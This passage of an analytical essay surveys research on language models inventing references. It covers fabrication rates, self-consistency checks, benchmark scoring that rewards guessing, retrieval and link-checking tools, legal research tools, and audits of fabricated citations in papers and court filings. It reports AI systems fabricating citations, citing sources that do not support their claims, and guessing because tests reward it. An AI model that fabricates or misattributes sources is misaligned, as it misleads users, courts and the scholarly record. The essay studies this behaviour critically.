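GPT-4's rate of invented references in the table ranges from 18% to 47%, so it depends heavily on what the model is asked for and how a study defines "invented." Chelli and colleagues counted a reference as invented if two of the title, first author and year were wrong, so their count includes some badly garbled references to real studies. Agrawal and colleagues asked about narrow topics, on which a model may know few works. Comparing rates from different studies can't establish a trend, but in all three studies that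 tested both models, GPT-4 invented fewer references than GPT-3.5.

The most useful result from Linardon and colleagues is that GPT-4o's rate of invented references varied by topic. It invented 6% of its references on major depression (4 of 68), compared with 28% on binge eating disorder (17 of 60) and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder (14 of 48), in which people are preoccupied with imagined or slight flaws in their appearance. Researchers have written much more about depression than about the other two. For example, they have run more than 100 clinical trials of digital treatments for depression but only about a dozen for binge eating. GPT-4o invented 46% of its references when asked for a specialised review of digital treatments for binge eating, compared with 17% for a general review of the same disorder.

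However, the pattern isn't consistent. Digital treatments for body dysmorphic disorder have had even fewer trials, but GPT-4o invented only 4 of 17 references on them, a smaller share than in its general review of that disorder. Each of the six figures comes from a single review, so one bad session could have shifted any of them. Linardon and colleagues don't report whether web search was off.

Of the 141 references to real works, 64 contained at least one error, most often in the DOI. Adding the 35 invented references gives 99 faulty references out of 176, or 56%. The paper's abstract gives the figure as "nearly two-thirds", which is too high. A reader can usually trace a real article despite a wrong page number, so these errors do less harm than an invented title.

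Newer models may rarely invent a whole reference. In *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026) mention in passing that they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce a completely invented citation, although it consistently added words to titles, named the wrong authors and gave invalid DOIs. They don't say how many times they tried or whether the chatbot could search. Search alone doesn't remove the problem. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found that 3% to 13% of the web addresses cited by models and agents with search had probably never existed.

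Models also favour famous works. Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, took 166 machine-learning papers, hid which works their in-text citations pointed to, and asked GPT-4 to suggest a reference for each citation. Its suggestions resembled the papers' original references in many ways but favoured much-cited works more strongly, even after allowing for the year, the venue and the number of authors. One would expect this bias in a model that learns by repetition, because frequent citation makes a title easier to retain. A suggested reference can therefore exist and still be a poor choice, if a less famous paper supports the claim better.

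Fame also affects what models say about invented works. In a test by Agrawal and colleagues, GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*. When the researchers asked three times who wrote it, GPT-4 named Hillier and Lieberman each time, who wrote the real textbook *Introduction to Operations Research*.

### Asking a model about its own references

Agrawal and colleagues tested whether a model can recognise references it has invented without consulting anything else. They asked the model directly whether a work exists, repeating the question ten times and recording how often the answer was yes. They also asked indirectly, by having the model name the work's authors in three separate sessions and then judge how far the lists overlapped. They took the indirect method from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions because invented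 details are less likely to match. For example, one model answered yes when asked whether the paper "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" exists, but attributed it to Gelles, Moitra and Sahai in one session and to Rao and Yehudayoff in another.

One measure of a method is how often it scores a randomly chosen real title above a randomly chosen invented one, where guessing would achieve 50%. With GPT-4, the indirect questions achieved about 88% and the best direct question about 89%. Indirect questions worked better than direct ones for GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model, and combining the two worked best for every model. For the smaller Llama models, all the methods barely distinguished invented titles from real ones.

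These failures follow from how the model produces references. Direct questions tended not to catch invented titles that sounded plausible, such as a survey of a topic that has no survey. Indirect questions didn't catch the invented operations research book, because its title led the model to name the same famous authors every time. They also rejected some real works whose titles the model remembered without their authors.

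Agrawal and colleagues conclude that a model can in a sense "know" that it is inventing a reference, and that changing how models generate text might reduce invention without retraining them. Whether this makes the invention dishonest depends on what counts as a model's belief. If a researcher cited an article and then named different authors each time someone asked, we would doubt that he believed the article existed. But he might have had no view until someone asked, and the same could be true of a model.

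I think the second description fits better. Inconsistent answers about authors suggest that the model has no stored answer, not that it is concealing the right one. Liu and colleagues' probes likewise seldom showed a model confidently stating the opposite of what it represented as true. So an invented reference is closer to bullshit in Frankfurt's sense than to a lie. Sarah Fisher's safeguard, making the model assess an answer before giving it, is therefore the right sort of remedy.

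Such a check can make a model more honest without making it truthful. A model that had often read the myth that people use only 10% of their brains, which Agrawal and colleagues mention, would repeat it consistently and pass the check. The model would also pass when it cited a nonexistent article that enough people had cited.

### Why models go on guessing

Kalai and colleagues argue that models keep guessing, even if they can often detect their guesses, because the usual tests reward it. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and "I don't know" scores zero, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds $L/(1+L)$, which is 50% for a penalty of one point and 75% for three.

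To test how this affects a remedy, they gave four models 4,326 short factual questions from the benchmark SimpleQA. The remedy was similar to the check on references. Each model answered each question twice, independently, and declined to answer if it judged that its two answers disagreed. The table shows the share of all questions that each model got right and wrong, with the wrong answers calculated from the published scores.

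| Model | Right | Wrong | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut GPT-5's wrong answers by about two thirds, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank GPT-5 lower for using it. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose stating the scoring rule in the question. When they did, the models declined more often as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, and the check improved every model's score at every penalty. With no penalty, the models used the check to choose the better of two guesses. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the check, so they would have scored higher by declining every question.

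This is good evidence that counting right answers makes a useful safeguard look harmful. It isn't direct evidence that scoring caused the guessing, since nobody trained two models under different scoring rules and compared them. Developers also don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it scores slightly lower on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini. GPT-5-mini declines many questions, while o4-mini answers nearly all of them and gets more than three quarters wrong.

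### Rarity or missing senses

If rarity in expert text causes invention, a model should invent more references on subjects that experts have written less about, and fewer to works that they cite often. The results on depression and on much-cited papers broadly agree with this. A lack of sensory contact would not predict these differences. GPT-4o has had no sensory contact with patients with depression or body dysmorphic disorder, yet the share of references it invented was nearly five times as large for body dysmorphic disorder as for depression. Models also lack sensory contact with national capitals, and Kalai and colleagues note that models rarely get these wrong.

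A defender of the perceptual view could answer that the model invents references because it has no contact with the catalogue, which is also part of the world. That is true, but the contact it lacks is reading, which doesn't require sight, since a blind librarian can read a catalogue in Braille.

The results are also a problem for the simplest deference view, that a model becomes truthful by learning from good sources. The titles of most articles were already in the training text, often many times. If Kalai and colleagues are right that a plain database built from the same text would be more reliable, the model went wrong because it lacked an exact record to consult, not because it lacked senses or experts. Similarly, a doctor may remember what a trial found but forget its title, and she gets the reference right by opening the journal.

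To separate rarity from other causes, researchers would have to control how often each article appears in the training text, keep its subject and quality the same, and then ask the model for references. Kalai and colleagues report that similar experiments on simpler facts, by Miao and Kearns (2025), largely confirmed the predicted relationship between errors, the singleton rate and calibration. For references, the comparison between mental disorders is only a rough substitute, because depression and body dysmorphic disorder differ in more than the number of papers about them.

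## Tests of models that look up their sources

The obvious remedy for invented references is to let the model look up titles in a database, which would be more reliable than its memory. All the major providers now connect their models to web search, and some companies sell chatbots that search court decisions or scientific papers. These systems still give wrong answers with references attached, and the errors can arise at several stages.

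### From a question to a reference

Suppose a user asks such a system whether a drug prevents strokes. The system first turns the question into a search, either by picking out keywords or by converting the question into a vector. It has already converted every passage in its collection in the same way, so that passages on similar subjects have similar vectors. It then compares the question's vector $q$ with each passage's vector $d$, typically by the cosine of the angle between them:

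$$\text{sim}(q,d)=\frac{q\cdot d}{\|q\|\,\|d\|}$$

The system ranks the passages by this score and copies the best few into the prompt with the question. The language model then writes an answer from them. The last step is to add references. In some systems, the model marks each sentence with the number of a passage, and an ordinary program fills in the title and address. In others, the model writes the whole reference itself. Still others search for a matching source once they have the answer.

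A false answer can begin with the search, because it ranks texts by how similar they are to the question, not by whether they answer it. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) asked Lexis+ AI, a legal research tool, about notable opinions by a fictional judge, Luther A. Wilgarten. The tool presented a real case as one of his, probably because the plaintiff was called William Luther. A search can also rank an early drug trial above a later one that overturned its findings, since the two reports may use nearly the same words.

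Even when the right trial is in the prompt, the model may misread it and report that strokes fell by a third when the trial found no difference. It may also add a sentence from memory, and if the system then attaches whichever passage looks closest, the result is an unsupported citation. The model can invent citations only if it writes out the references itself, because a model that can only choose between numbered passages cannot cite an article that isn't in the collection.

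### Existence and support

Researchers can check whether each source exists, and they can check whether it supports the claim attached to it. Suppose an answer about stroke drugs makes ten claims and gives a source for each. Nine of the sources exist, and seven support their claims. Then

$$\text{existence rate}=\frac{9}{10}=90\%,\qquad \text{support rate}=\frac{7}{10}=70\%$$

The answer contains one invented citation and two that don't support their claims. A study that discards the invented one before measuring support will report that 7 of the remaining 9, or about 78%, support their claims.

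If a program replaces the invented source with a real article about something else, the existence rate rises to 100% but the support rate stays at 70%. Neither rate measures truth, because a claim can be true even if its source doesn't support it, and a source that does support a claim can be wrong. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source can support a claim and still be inadequate for the user's purpose. For example, a drug trial in middle-aged men may not help an 80-year-old woman decide whether to take the drug.

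Rao and colleagues cite a 2023 audit of AI search engines by Nelson Liu, Tianyi Zhang and Percy Liang, in which the engines' citations fully supported only 51.5% of their sentences.

### Dead links

Rao and colleagues' own study, from April 2026, checked whether the web pages that models cite exist or once existed. They collected web addresses from ten models and agents that had answered 100 research questions, and from three newer models that had answered experts' questions in 32 fields. The newer models supplied 168,021 addresses. For the other ten, the abstract gives 53,090, but the counts by model add up to 23,269. The researchers tried to open each page and, if it didn't open, looked for a saved copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted a dead address as stale if it had a saved copy and as hallucinated if it didn't.

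On the 100 research questions, 5% to 18% of the addresses each model gave didn't open. These include the 3% to 13%, mentioned earlier, that counted as hallucinated. Four OpenAI models with search, including GPT-4.1, had no stale links. They had apparently made up all their dead links, which suggests that they sometimes wrote addresses from memory instead of copying them from search results.

Deep-research agents search and read repeatedly before they write a long report. Their pooled rate of hallucinated addresses was 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for models with ordinary search. But the study included only two such agents. Google's, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rate of 13.3%, the highest in the study, while OpenAI's had 3.5%, lower than six of the eight simpler systems. The pooled rate therefore reflects Google's agent more than deep research in general.

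Among the experts' questions, about 4% of the links Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave on mathematics questions didn't open, compared with 17% in health care and medicine.

Rao and colleagues call their rates of hallucinated addresses lower bounds. The rates could also be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved counts as hallucinated once it disappears.

The researchers then gave three models a short program for checking links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. These figures cover only links the program could confirm as dead. It couldn't classify another 10% to 20% of links, often because the site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified links in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the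 true rates after correction were probably between 1% and 3%.

A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, used the same program but kept proposing addresses that had already failed, and 7.5% of its final links were dead. Similarly, the models in Pradhan and Goley's experiment could spot impossible statistics and still rely on them. Even when a model uses the program well, the program accepts any page that opens, whatever the page contains.

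### Programs that check references

A reference to an article has several parts, and each can be wrong. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CiteAudit*, built a test set of 6,475 sound references and 2,967 bad ones. They made 2,500 of the bad ones, mostly by altering real references, and found the other 467 in real manuscripts. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, describe a checker called CiteTracer and a test set of 2,450 references, which includes a "potential" category for cases that a program can't safely settle, such as an author cited by a nickname.

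| Checker | Test set | Bad references caught | Sound references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | CiteAudit, made by researchers | 91% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | CiteAudit, from real manuscripts | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CiteAudit, made by researchers | 99% | 94% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CiteAudit, from real manuscripts | 75% | 26% |
| Shi and colleagues' system | CiteAudit, made by researchers | 97% | 4% |
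| Shi and colleagues' system | CiteAudit, from real manuscripts | 95% | 5% |
| GPT-5.5 | CiteTracer | 97% | 6% |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | CiteTracer | 87% | 2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | CiteTracer | 46% | 3% |
| CiteTracer | CiteTracer | 99.8% | 3% |

GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the sound references in one half of the test by Shi and colleagues and nearly half of them in the other, though the researchers think the two halves agree well. They also noticed that chatbots often didn't reliably search when told to. A model that skips the search has to judge a reference by whether it looks familiar, and relying on familiarity is what produced invented references in the first place.

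Li and colleagues also ran CiteTracer on 957 references that conference organisers had already rejected as fabricated. It flagged 929 as hallucinated and the other 28 as "potential". But the set contained no sound references, so a program that rejected everything would have scored perfectly.

Five freely available checkers did much worse on sound references in Badalova and Mayr's *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026). The test used 104 references from three documents, 33 of them bad. RefChecker caught 32 of the bad references but also flagged 36 of the 71 sound ones. HalluCiteChecker flagged the fewest sound references, 20, but missed 15 of the bad ones.

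False alarms matter because most references are sound. Suppose one reference in a hundred is bad, and a checker performs as well as Shi and colleagues' system did on real manuscripts. The probability that a flagged reference is really bad is then

$$\frac{0.951\times 0.01}{0.951\times 0.01+0.052\times 0.99}\approx 0.16$$

About five out of six warnings about references would be wrong. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, used an automatic checker on its 2026 submissions and reported a significant rate of false alarms. So somebody still has to look up each flagged reference before accusing an author.

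Neither test set covers what the cited works found, although CiteAudit's subtitle is *You Cited It, But Did You Read It?* A system could score perfectly on both and still miss every citation that doesn't support the claim it is attached to.

### Legal research

Magesh and colleagues checked whether cited sources supported the answers, as well as whether the sources existed. In spring 2024 they put 202 legal questions, nearly all registered in advance, to three commercial tools that search legal documents, and graded the answers by hand. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it, and as incomplete if the tool declined to answer, missed the question or gave no source. They also compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had found to identify the causes of the error, and there could be more than one.

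| | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate answers | 65% | 42% | 20% |
| Incomplete answers | 18% | 25% | 62% |
| Hallucinated answers | 17% | 33% | 17% |
| Hallucinations involving poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a source that didn't apply | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Hallucinations involving a reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |

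Lexis+ AI often failed to find the right documents. Westlaw's tool more often found relevant documents but misreported them. It cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the court had held, and in another answer it attributed a defendant's position to the court. Checking the links would not have caught either error. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, a claim Magesh and colleagues accept only in the narrow sense that the links lead to real documents.

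All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4, which answered without search, but this was partly because they answered less often. When Westlaw's tool and Ask Practical Law AI did answer, their answers were not significantly more trustworthy than GPT-4's.

The errors about which source applies bear most directly on deference. Courts contradict each other, and lawyers resolve this by the rank of the court and the date of the decision. Lexis+ AI presented a rule from a California case, *Arturo D.*, as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Westlaw's tool produced an answer in which the Nebraska Supreme Court had reversed the US Supreme Court on federal law, which a state court has no power to do. Both tools had access to expert text but didn't follow the experts' rules for deciding which source prevails.

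These results are old for AI products, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) warns readers to treat them with caution. A later test, Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT, three legal tools (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage) and a group of lawyers. The four AI products scored within four points of each other (LawNext, 2025), and the lawyers scored lower (Robbie, *AI outperforms lawyers in legal research, new study reveals*, 2025). The score combines accuracy with other criteria, such as the authority of the sources, so comparing it with the 2024 rates wouldn't show how far hallucination has fallen.

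Errors still occur. In April 2026 a federal appeals court found mistakes in a brief that a lawyer had prepared, apparently after August 2025, with CoCounsel, Westlaw's AI assistant.

### Medicine and science

In medicine, Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and colleagues (2025) built SourceCheckup, which tests whether the cited sources support each statement in a model's answer. *When fluency outpaces provenance* reports that even when models with retrieval gave working links, the sources did not always fully support the statements. The SourceCheckup study also found that only 40% to 70% of web addresses were valid when models had no search, and concluded that retrieval prevents invented addresses. Rao and colleagues later showed that retrieval does not always prevent them.

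Developers can also build the support test into the system. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* describes a method for splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one against retrieved documents. The method helped smaller models most. In a related randomised study, doctors trusted AI recommendations considerably more when these were presented as separate claims with links to clinical guidelines. The extra trust is a benefit only if the guidelines support the claims.

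Several systems search scientific papers. One of them, OpenScholar, combines a fairly small model (8 billion parameters) with an index of 45 million papers. *MuninAI* (Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti, 2026) reports that OpenScholar's developers found that, on biomedical questions, a leading model without retrieval invented most of the papers it cited and OpenScholar did not.

They also report how an earlier system, PaperQA2, compared with nine human experts on questions about individual papers. PaperQA2 answered 66% of all questions correctly, and the experts answered 68%. PaperQA2 declined to answer more often than the experts did, but it got 85% of the questions it answered right, compared with their 74%. Because there were only nine experts, the human figures are uncertain by about ten points. A test called PaperArena uses harder questions that require combining several papers. The best system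 on it, using Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 39%, while people with doctoral-level training scored 84%.

In 2026, Fischer and colleagues built Munin, a system that lets an openly available model search a research group's papers repeatedly, read them in full and quote a supporting sentence. On 199 questions, it raised accuracy from 39% to 87%. Munin could also use the internet, and internet access accounted for 17 to 21 percentage points. Simple retrieval, which puts the five best-matching passages in the prompt, did worse than no retrieval with each of the three models they tried. This may be because passages that only look relevant can distract a model, an effect that Magesh and colleagues also describe.

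Fischer and colleagues then removed from the collection the paper that contained the answer, cut off internet access and asked again. With two of the models, Munin declined to answer about nine in ten of the questions it had got right before, and with the third, about eight in ten. These refusals are better evidence that Munin relied on a source than a reference at the end of a sentence would be.

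Human authors make citation errors of this kind too. Fischer and colleagues say CiteTracer distinguishes whether a source exists from whether it supports a claim, but CiteTracer checks only bibliographic details. Unless an earlier version of that work did more, this is a small unsupported citation.

### Experts or contact with the world

OpenScholar cited far fewer nonexistent papers than a model without retrieval, and retrieval more than doubled Munin's accuracy. Since retrieval gives a model more text but no new senses, these gains suggest that missing senses aren't the main cause of false answers. The removal test fits the deference view especially well, because that view requires a speaker's statements to depend on what competent people have found out.

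Munin's results with simple retrieval show, however, that expert text in the prompt isn't enough. The model did well when it could search again, open the whole paper and decline to answer if it found nothing. O'Madagain's man with the artichokes likewise depended on being able to ask a grocer.

Retrieval also strengthens the perceptual view's reply that a catalogue is part of the world too. When Rao and colleagues' program tries an address, the result depends on whether the page is there, not on what anyone has written about it. If the page doesn't open, the model tries another address. It learns from the result of its action, like someone who opens a cupboard to check for milk.

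A model needs no camera or body to make contact with its sources, but this contact settles only claims about pages and articles. A model that opens a trial report is in contact with what the researchers wrote about their patients, but not with the patients themselves.

In law, the two views are harder to separate. A court makes its holding in the written decision itself, whereas a clinical trial report only describes the patients. A tool that reads the decision is therefore in contact with the fact itself and is also consulting the authority on it. Westlaw's tool had access to *Robers* and still reported the opposite of the holding. Neither direct observation nor a better source would have corrected the answer, because the tool misinterpreted the decision it cited.

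## Audits of invented citations in published work

Audits of published work count the false references that reached print. Laboratory tests don't measure this, because a researcher or lawyer can look up each reference that a chatbot suggests and delete the bad ones. Published papers are also part of the record that people and models rely on when they defer to experts, so false references in them are a problem for the deference view in particular.

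### How to tell that a work doesn't exist

A failed search doesn't prove that a reference is invented. The author may have misspelt the title, the work may be a leaflet that no database covers, or software may have garbled the reference while extracting it from a PDF. The two largest audits handle these cases differently.

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited biomedical papers for a letter in *The Lancet* in May 2026. They checked references with a DOI or a PubMed number, either of which leads to the record of one article. As Badalova and Mayr describe the method, the researchers compared each reference with this record and, if the two didn't match, searched for the title in four databases. They counted a reference as fabricated only if it failed both tests. An author who mistypes a DOI usually still gives a real title, so this rule excludes most slips. The researchers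 also used AI to set aside formatting problems such as abbreviated titles, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

An audit of 97.1 million references from about 2.5 million papers found 4,046 fabricated ones in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one fabricated reference. The share rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026, about a tenfold increase since 2023. Retraction Watch gives the increase as twelvefold, but Tay, a librarian at Singapore Management University, explains that this refers to the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers.

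In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked up 111 million references by title, but didn't try to decide whether any particular one was invented. The references came from 2.5 million papers in arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which hold preprints (papers posted before peer review), and PubMed Central, which holds journal articles. The researchers found 95.1% of the titles in two large indexes. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove references to non-academic sources and clean up badly extracted titles. This left 1.54% unmatched, which they looked for in Google Scholar.

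Some references remained unmatched even in papers from before ChatGPT, at a fairly steady rate. Zhao and colleagues treat this rate as ordinary error and count only the excess above it. In simplified form, if papers from month $t$ contain $N_t$ references, of which a share $u_t$ is unmatched, and the share before ChatGPT was $u_0$, then the estimated number of invented references is

$$H_t = N_t\,(u_t-u_0)$$

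Suppose 1.0% of references used to be unmatched, and the share rises to 1.4% in a later month with a million references. The estimate from that increase is 4,000 invented references, although nobody can tell which of the 14,000 unmatched references they are.

By August 2025 the excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which covers mainly social science and law. This came to 12,738 invented references that month. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 for all of 2025, assuming the trend continued to December.

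The two audits differ greatly on the size of the problem. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references in PubMed Central for August 2025, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found there in more than three years. Their Lancet figure is probably much too low, because the audit left out references without identifiers. Practical Neurology also notes that the Lancet researchers estimated how many of their flagged references were fabricated, but not how many fabrications they had missed. Zhao and colleagues assume that ordinary errors stayed constant, so their estimate would be too high if, for example, authors now cite more works that are too new for the indexes. They report similar results from other versions of their calculation. So the evidence for a steep rise is strong, but the total is uncertain.

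### Conference papers checked by hand

Smaller audits, in which people looked up every suspicious reference, are more reliable about individual papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined 17,842 papers from three conferences on language technology. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,381 papers from conferences on AI and computer security, and 16 people spent about a month checking the 2,530 references that its software flagged. *Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2027) examined research on how to teach computing. In its clearest comparison, it found 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the SIGCSE Technical Symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

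| Field | Papers with an invented reference, earlier | Papers with an invented reference, later |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedicine (the Lancet audit) | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Language technology (Sakai and colleagues) | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| AI and security (*GhostCite*) | 0.89% (2020–2024 average) | 1.61% (2025) |
| Computing education, one conference (Denny and colleagues) | 3 papers (2025) | 7 papers (2026) |

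Most suspicious references turned out not to be invented. Sakai and colleagues' software flagged references in 2,950 papers, but only 295 of these papers contained an invented one. Denny and colleagues confirmed 30 of 464 candidates from several conferences and a journal. Many of the apparent errors in their wider checks arose because the reference stored in the publisher's database differed from the one printed in the paper.

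The audits also define invention differently. Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues confirmed as invented, 13 were to works that don't exist. The other 17 had the title of a real paper but false details, including at least one invented or wrong author in each case. Zhao and colleagues, who matched only titles, would not have counted these 17. The difference in definitions doesn't much affect the increase at the SIGCSE symposium, but it means that percentages from different fields aren't directly comparable.

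### Whether chatbots caused the rise

Zhao and colleagues found the steepest increase from mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. On arXiv, subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing had more invented references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers. Most of the increase came from papers with only a few invented references, as would be expected if many authors were accepting a chatbot's suggestions without looking up each one, rather than a few people submitting entirely fake papers.

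But people cited nonexistent works before chatbots did. The *GhostCite* figure of 0.89% covers 2020 to 2024, and a large share of those papers predate ChatGPT. Topaz and colleagues list paper mills (businesses that sell fake articles) and deliberate misconduct as other possible causes.

An audit can't establish what caused a particular false reference, because auditors see only the paper, not the prompts behind it. They can't tell which model the author used, if any, whether it could search the web, or whether anyone checked the references. A single false reference in a list of 40 could come from an author who looked up the other 39 or from one who looked up none. In the survey by Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in references without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they don't inspect references thoroughly. Carelessness is therefore a likely explanation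 in general, but the researchers didn't ask people about a known false reference in their own papers.

An audit of published work doesn't measure how often models invent references. An error rate of 0.27% in print is compatible with a far higher rate in the chatbot's answers if authors delete most of the bad ones. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a laboratory test, reported in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. Five models first released in 2026 still invented 35% of references when they had no web search.

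### Who cites invented works and who gets the credit

Zhao and colleagues compared authors who cited invented works with others who published in the same field at the same time. Before 2023, senior authors on the affected arXiv papers had published 62% fewer papers than their counterparts. The difference was 73% on SSRN and 27% in PubMed Central. People working alone or in small teams also cited invented works at higher rates. Newcomers know less of the literature, so they are less likely to notice that a title is unfamiliar, and a small team has fewer people who might notice.

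By 2025 these authors had caught up in output. Relative to their counterparts, their number of papers had roughly doubled on arXiv and tripled on SSRN. Zhao and colleagues suspect that chatbots helped them write faster. If so, the people most likely to let a false reference through are now writing many more papers.

Many of the authors named in invented references don't exist, but when real researchers get undeserved credit, it goes mainly to those who are already well credited. The real researchers whose names appeared had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those named in comparable real references, and were somewhat more likely to have a man's name. This fits the way a model writes a reference from memory. Sometimes a real author also loses credit. Denny and colleagues found a real paper on AI code generation attributed to three prominent scholars who hadn't written it.

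### Court filings and a report on children's health

The best-known case outside science is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a passenger's lawsuit against an airline. The passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*. When the court asked about the decisions, the lawyers submitted what looked like copies of them, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion.

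Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of court cases in which someone relied on material an AI made up. It generally includes a case only if a court found or implied that this happened, so an opponent's accusation isn't enough (Charlotin, *AI Hallucination Cases*). *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that the database contained 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Most involve people who represent themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

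The number of new cases has fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in about the first half of the fourth. Charlotin credits better models and tools, and told Robert that he didn't think there were that many cases, "all things considered". Courts may also be less inclined to write about these errors now that they are no longer surprising. The paper audits can't show whether invented citations have also become less common in science, because Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025 and the Lancet audit's in February 2026. The trend in science may differ because reviewers, unlike opposing lawyers, gain nothing by exposing a false citation.

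Governments have published invented references too. In May 2025 a US commission chaired by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., released the "Make America Healthy Again" report on chronic disease in children, with more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS reported that seven of the cited works did not appear to exist. One was a study of anxiety in adolescents attributed to the epidemiologist Katherine Keyes, who said she hadn't written it. The report also misdescribed real studies. The sleep researcher Mariana Figueiro said that hers had involved college students, not children.

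*The Washington Post* then found that some web addresses in the reference list contained a tag that ChatGPT attaches to its sources. This is more direct evidence of chatbot use than any of the audits of papers have. The White House blamed "formatting issues", and the government posted a corrected version. Keyes and Figueiro could recognise the errors because the references named their own work, but a parent or a chatbot searching for an authoritative source on children's health would have found a government report with hundreds of references.

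### From a false reference to an entry in the record

A chatbot might give a researcher a made-up title about a stroke drug, which the researcher then cites in a preprint. Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't systematically check references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references get past them, even though rejected manuscripts contain far more on average. Journals do little better. When the researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references into PubMed Central, 85.3% of those references were still there. Some were presumably ordinary errors, which reviewers have less reason to correct. The most prestigious journals had fewer invented references and the least prestigious had more, but prestige made no consistent difference among the journals in between.

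Next, Google Scholar and similar services scan the paper's reference list and create an entry for the made-up work, as they do for real works found only in citations. Zhao and colleagues found that such entries have multiplied since 2024. Another researcher who searches for the title can then find the entry and copy it into a new paper.

Sakai and colleagues report that at least two published papers cite "Distraction-based attack prompts: An effective jailbreaking method for LLMs", attributed to Chen, Kumar and Yang. Google Scholar lists it in the proceedings of a 2024 conference, but the proceedings don't contain it, and Sakai and colleagues couldn't find a paper with a similar title anywhere. Nobody knows whether the second paper copied the citation from the first, from Google Scholar or from a chatbot. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar also both hold a faulty entry for a real OpenAI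 report. The entry's errors have spread to hundreds of later citations, which shows how readily researchers copy entries without opening the work.

Copying can even cause auditors to miss an invented work. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with the same title. This rule is sensible for obscure books, but it would also accept an invented article if enough papers had copied the citation.

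In the last step, a model trains on these papers and learns the title. To look for signs of this, Topaz and colleagues took 50 passages from published papers, removed a fabricated reference from each, and asked 26 models to supply the missing one. The models often invented a reference but hardly ever the published one, and the identifiers matched in only 0.1% of cases. This is good evidence that models aren't yet repeating published fabrications. It's less reassuring about the future, because most of the fabrications are too recent for the older models to have trained on them, and a title that appears in print once is hard for a model to retain. Titles that people copy would appear more often and so be easier to retain.

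The false jailbreaking paper shows how semantic deference can work normally while epistemic deference fails. Someone who copies its title from Google Scholar uses the name just as earlier writers did, as Kripke's account of names requires. But the chain of uses leads back only to a piece of text, because there was never an article, so the name being passed on is empty. Epistemic deference fails because a reader who sees two papers cite the same work may assume that two groups of experts have read it. Copied sources should count only once, and this one should not count at all.

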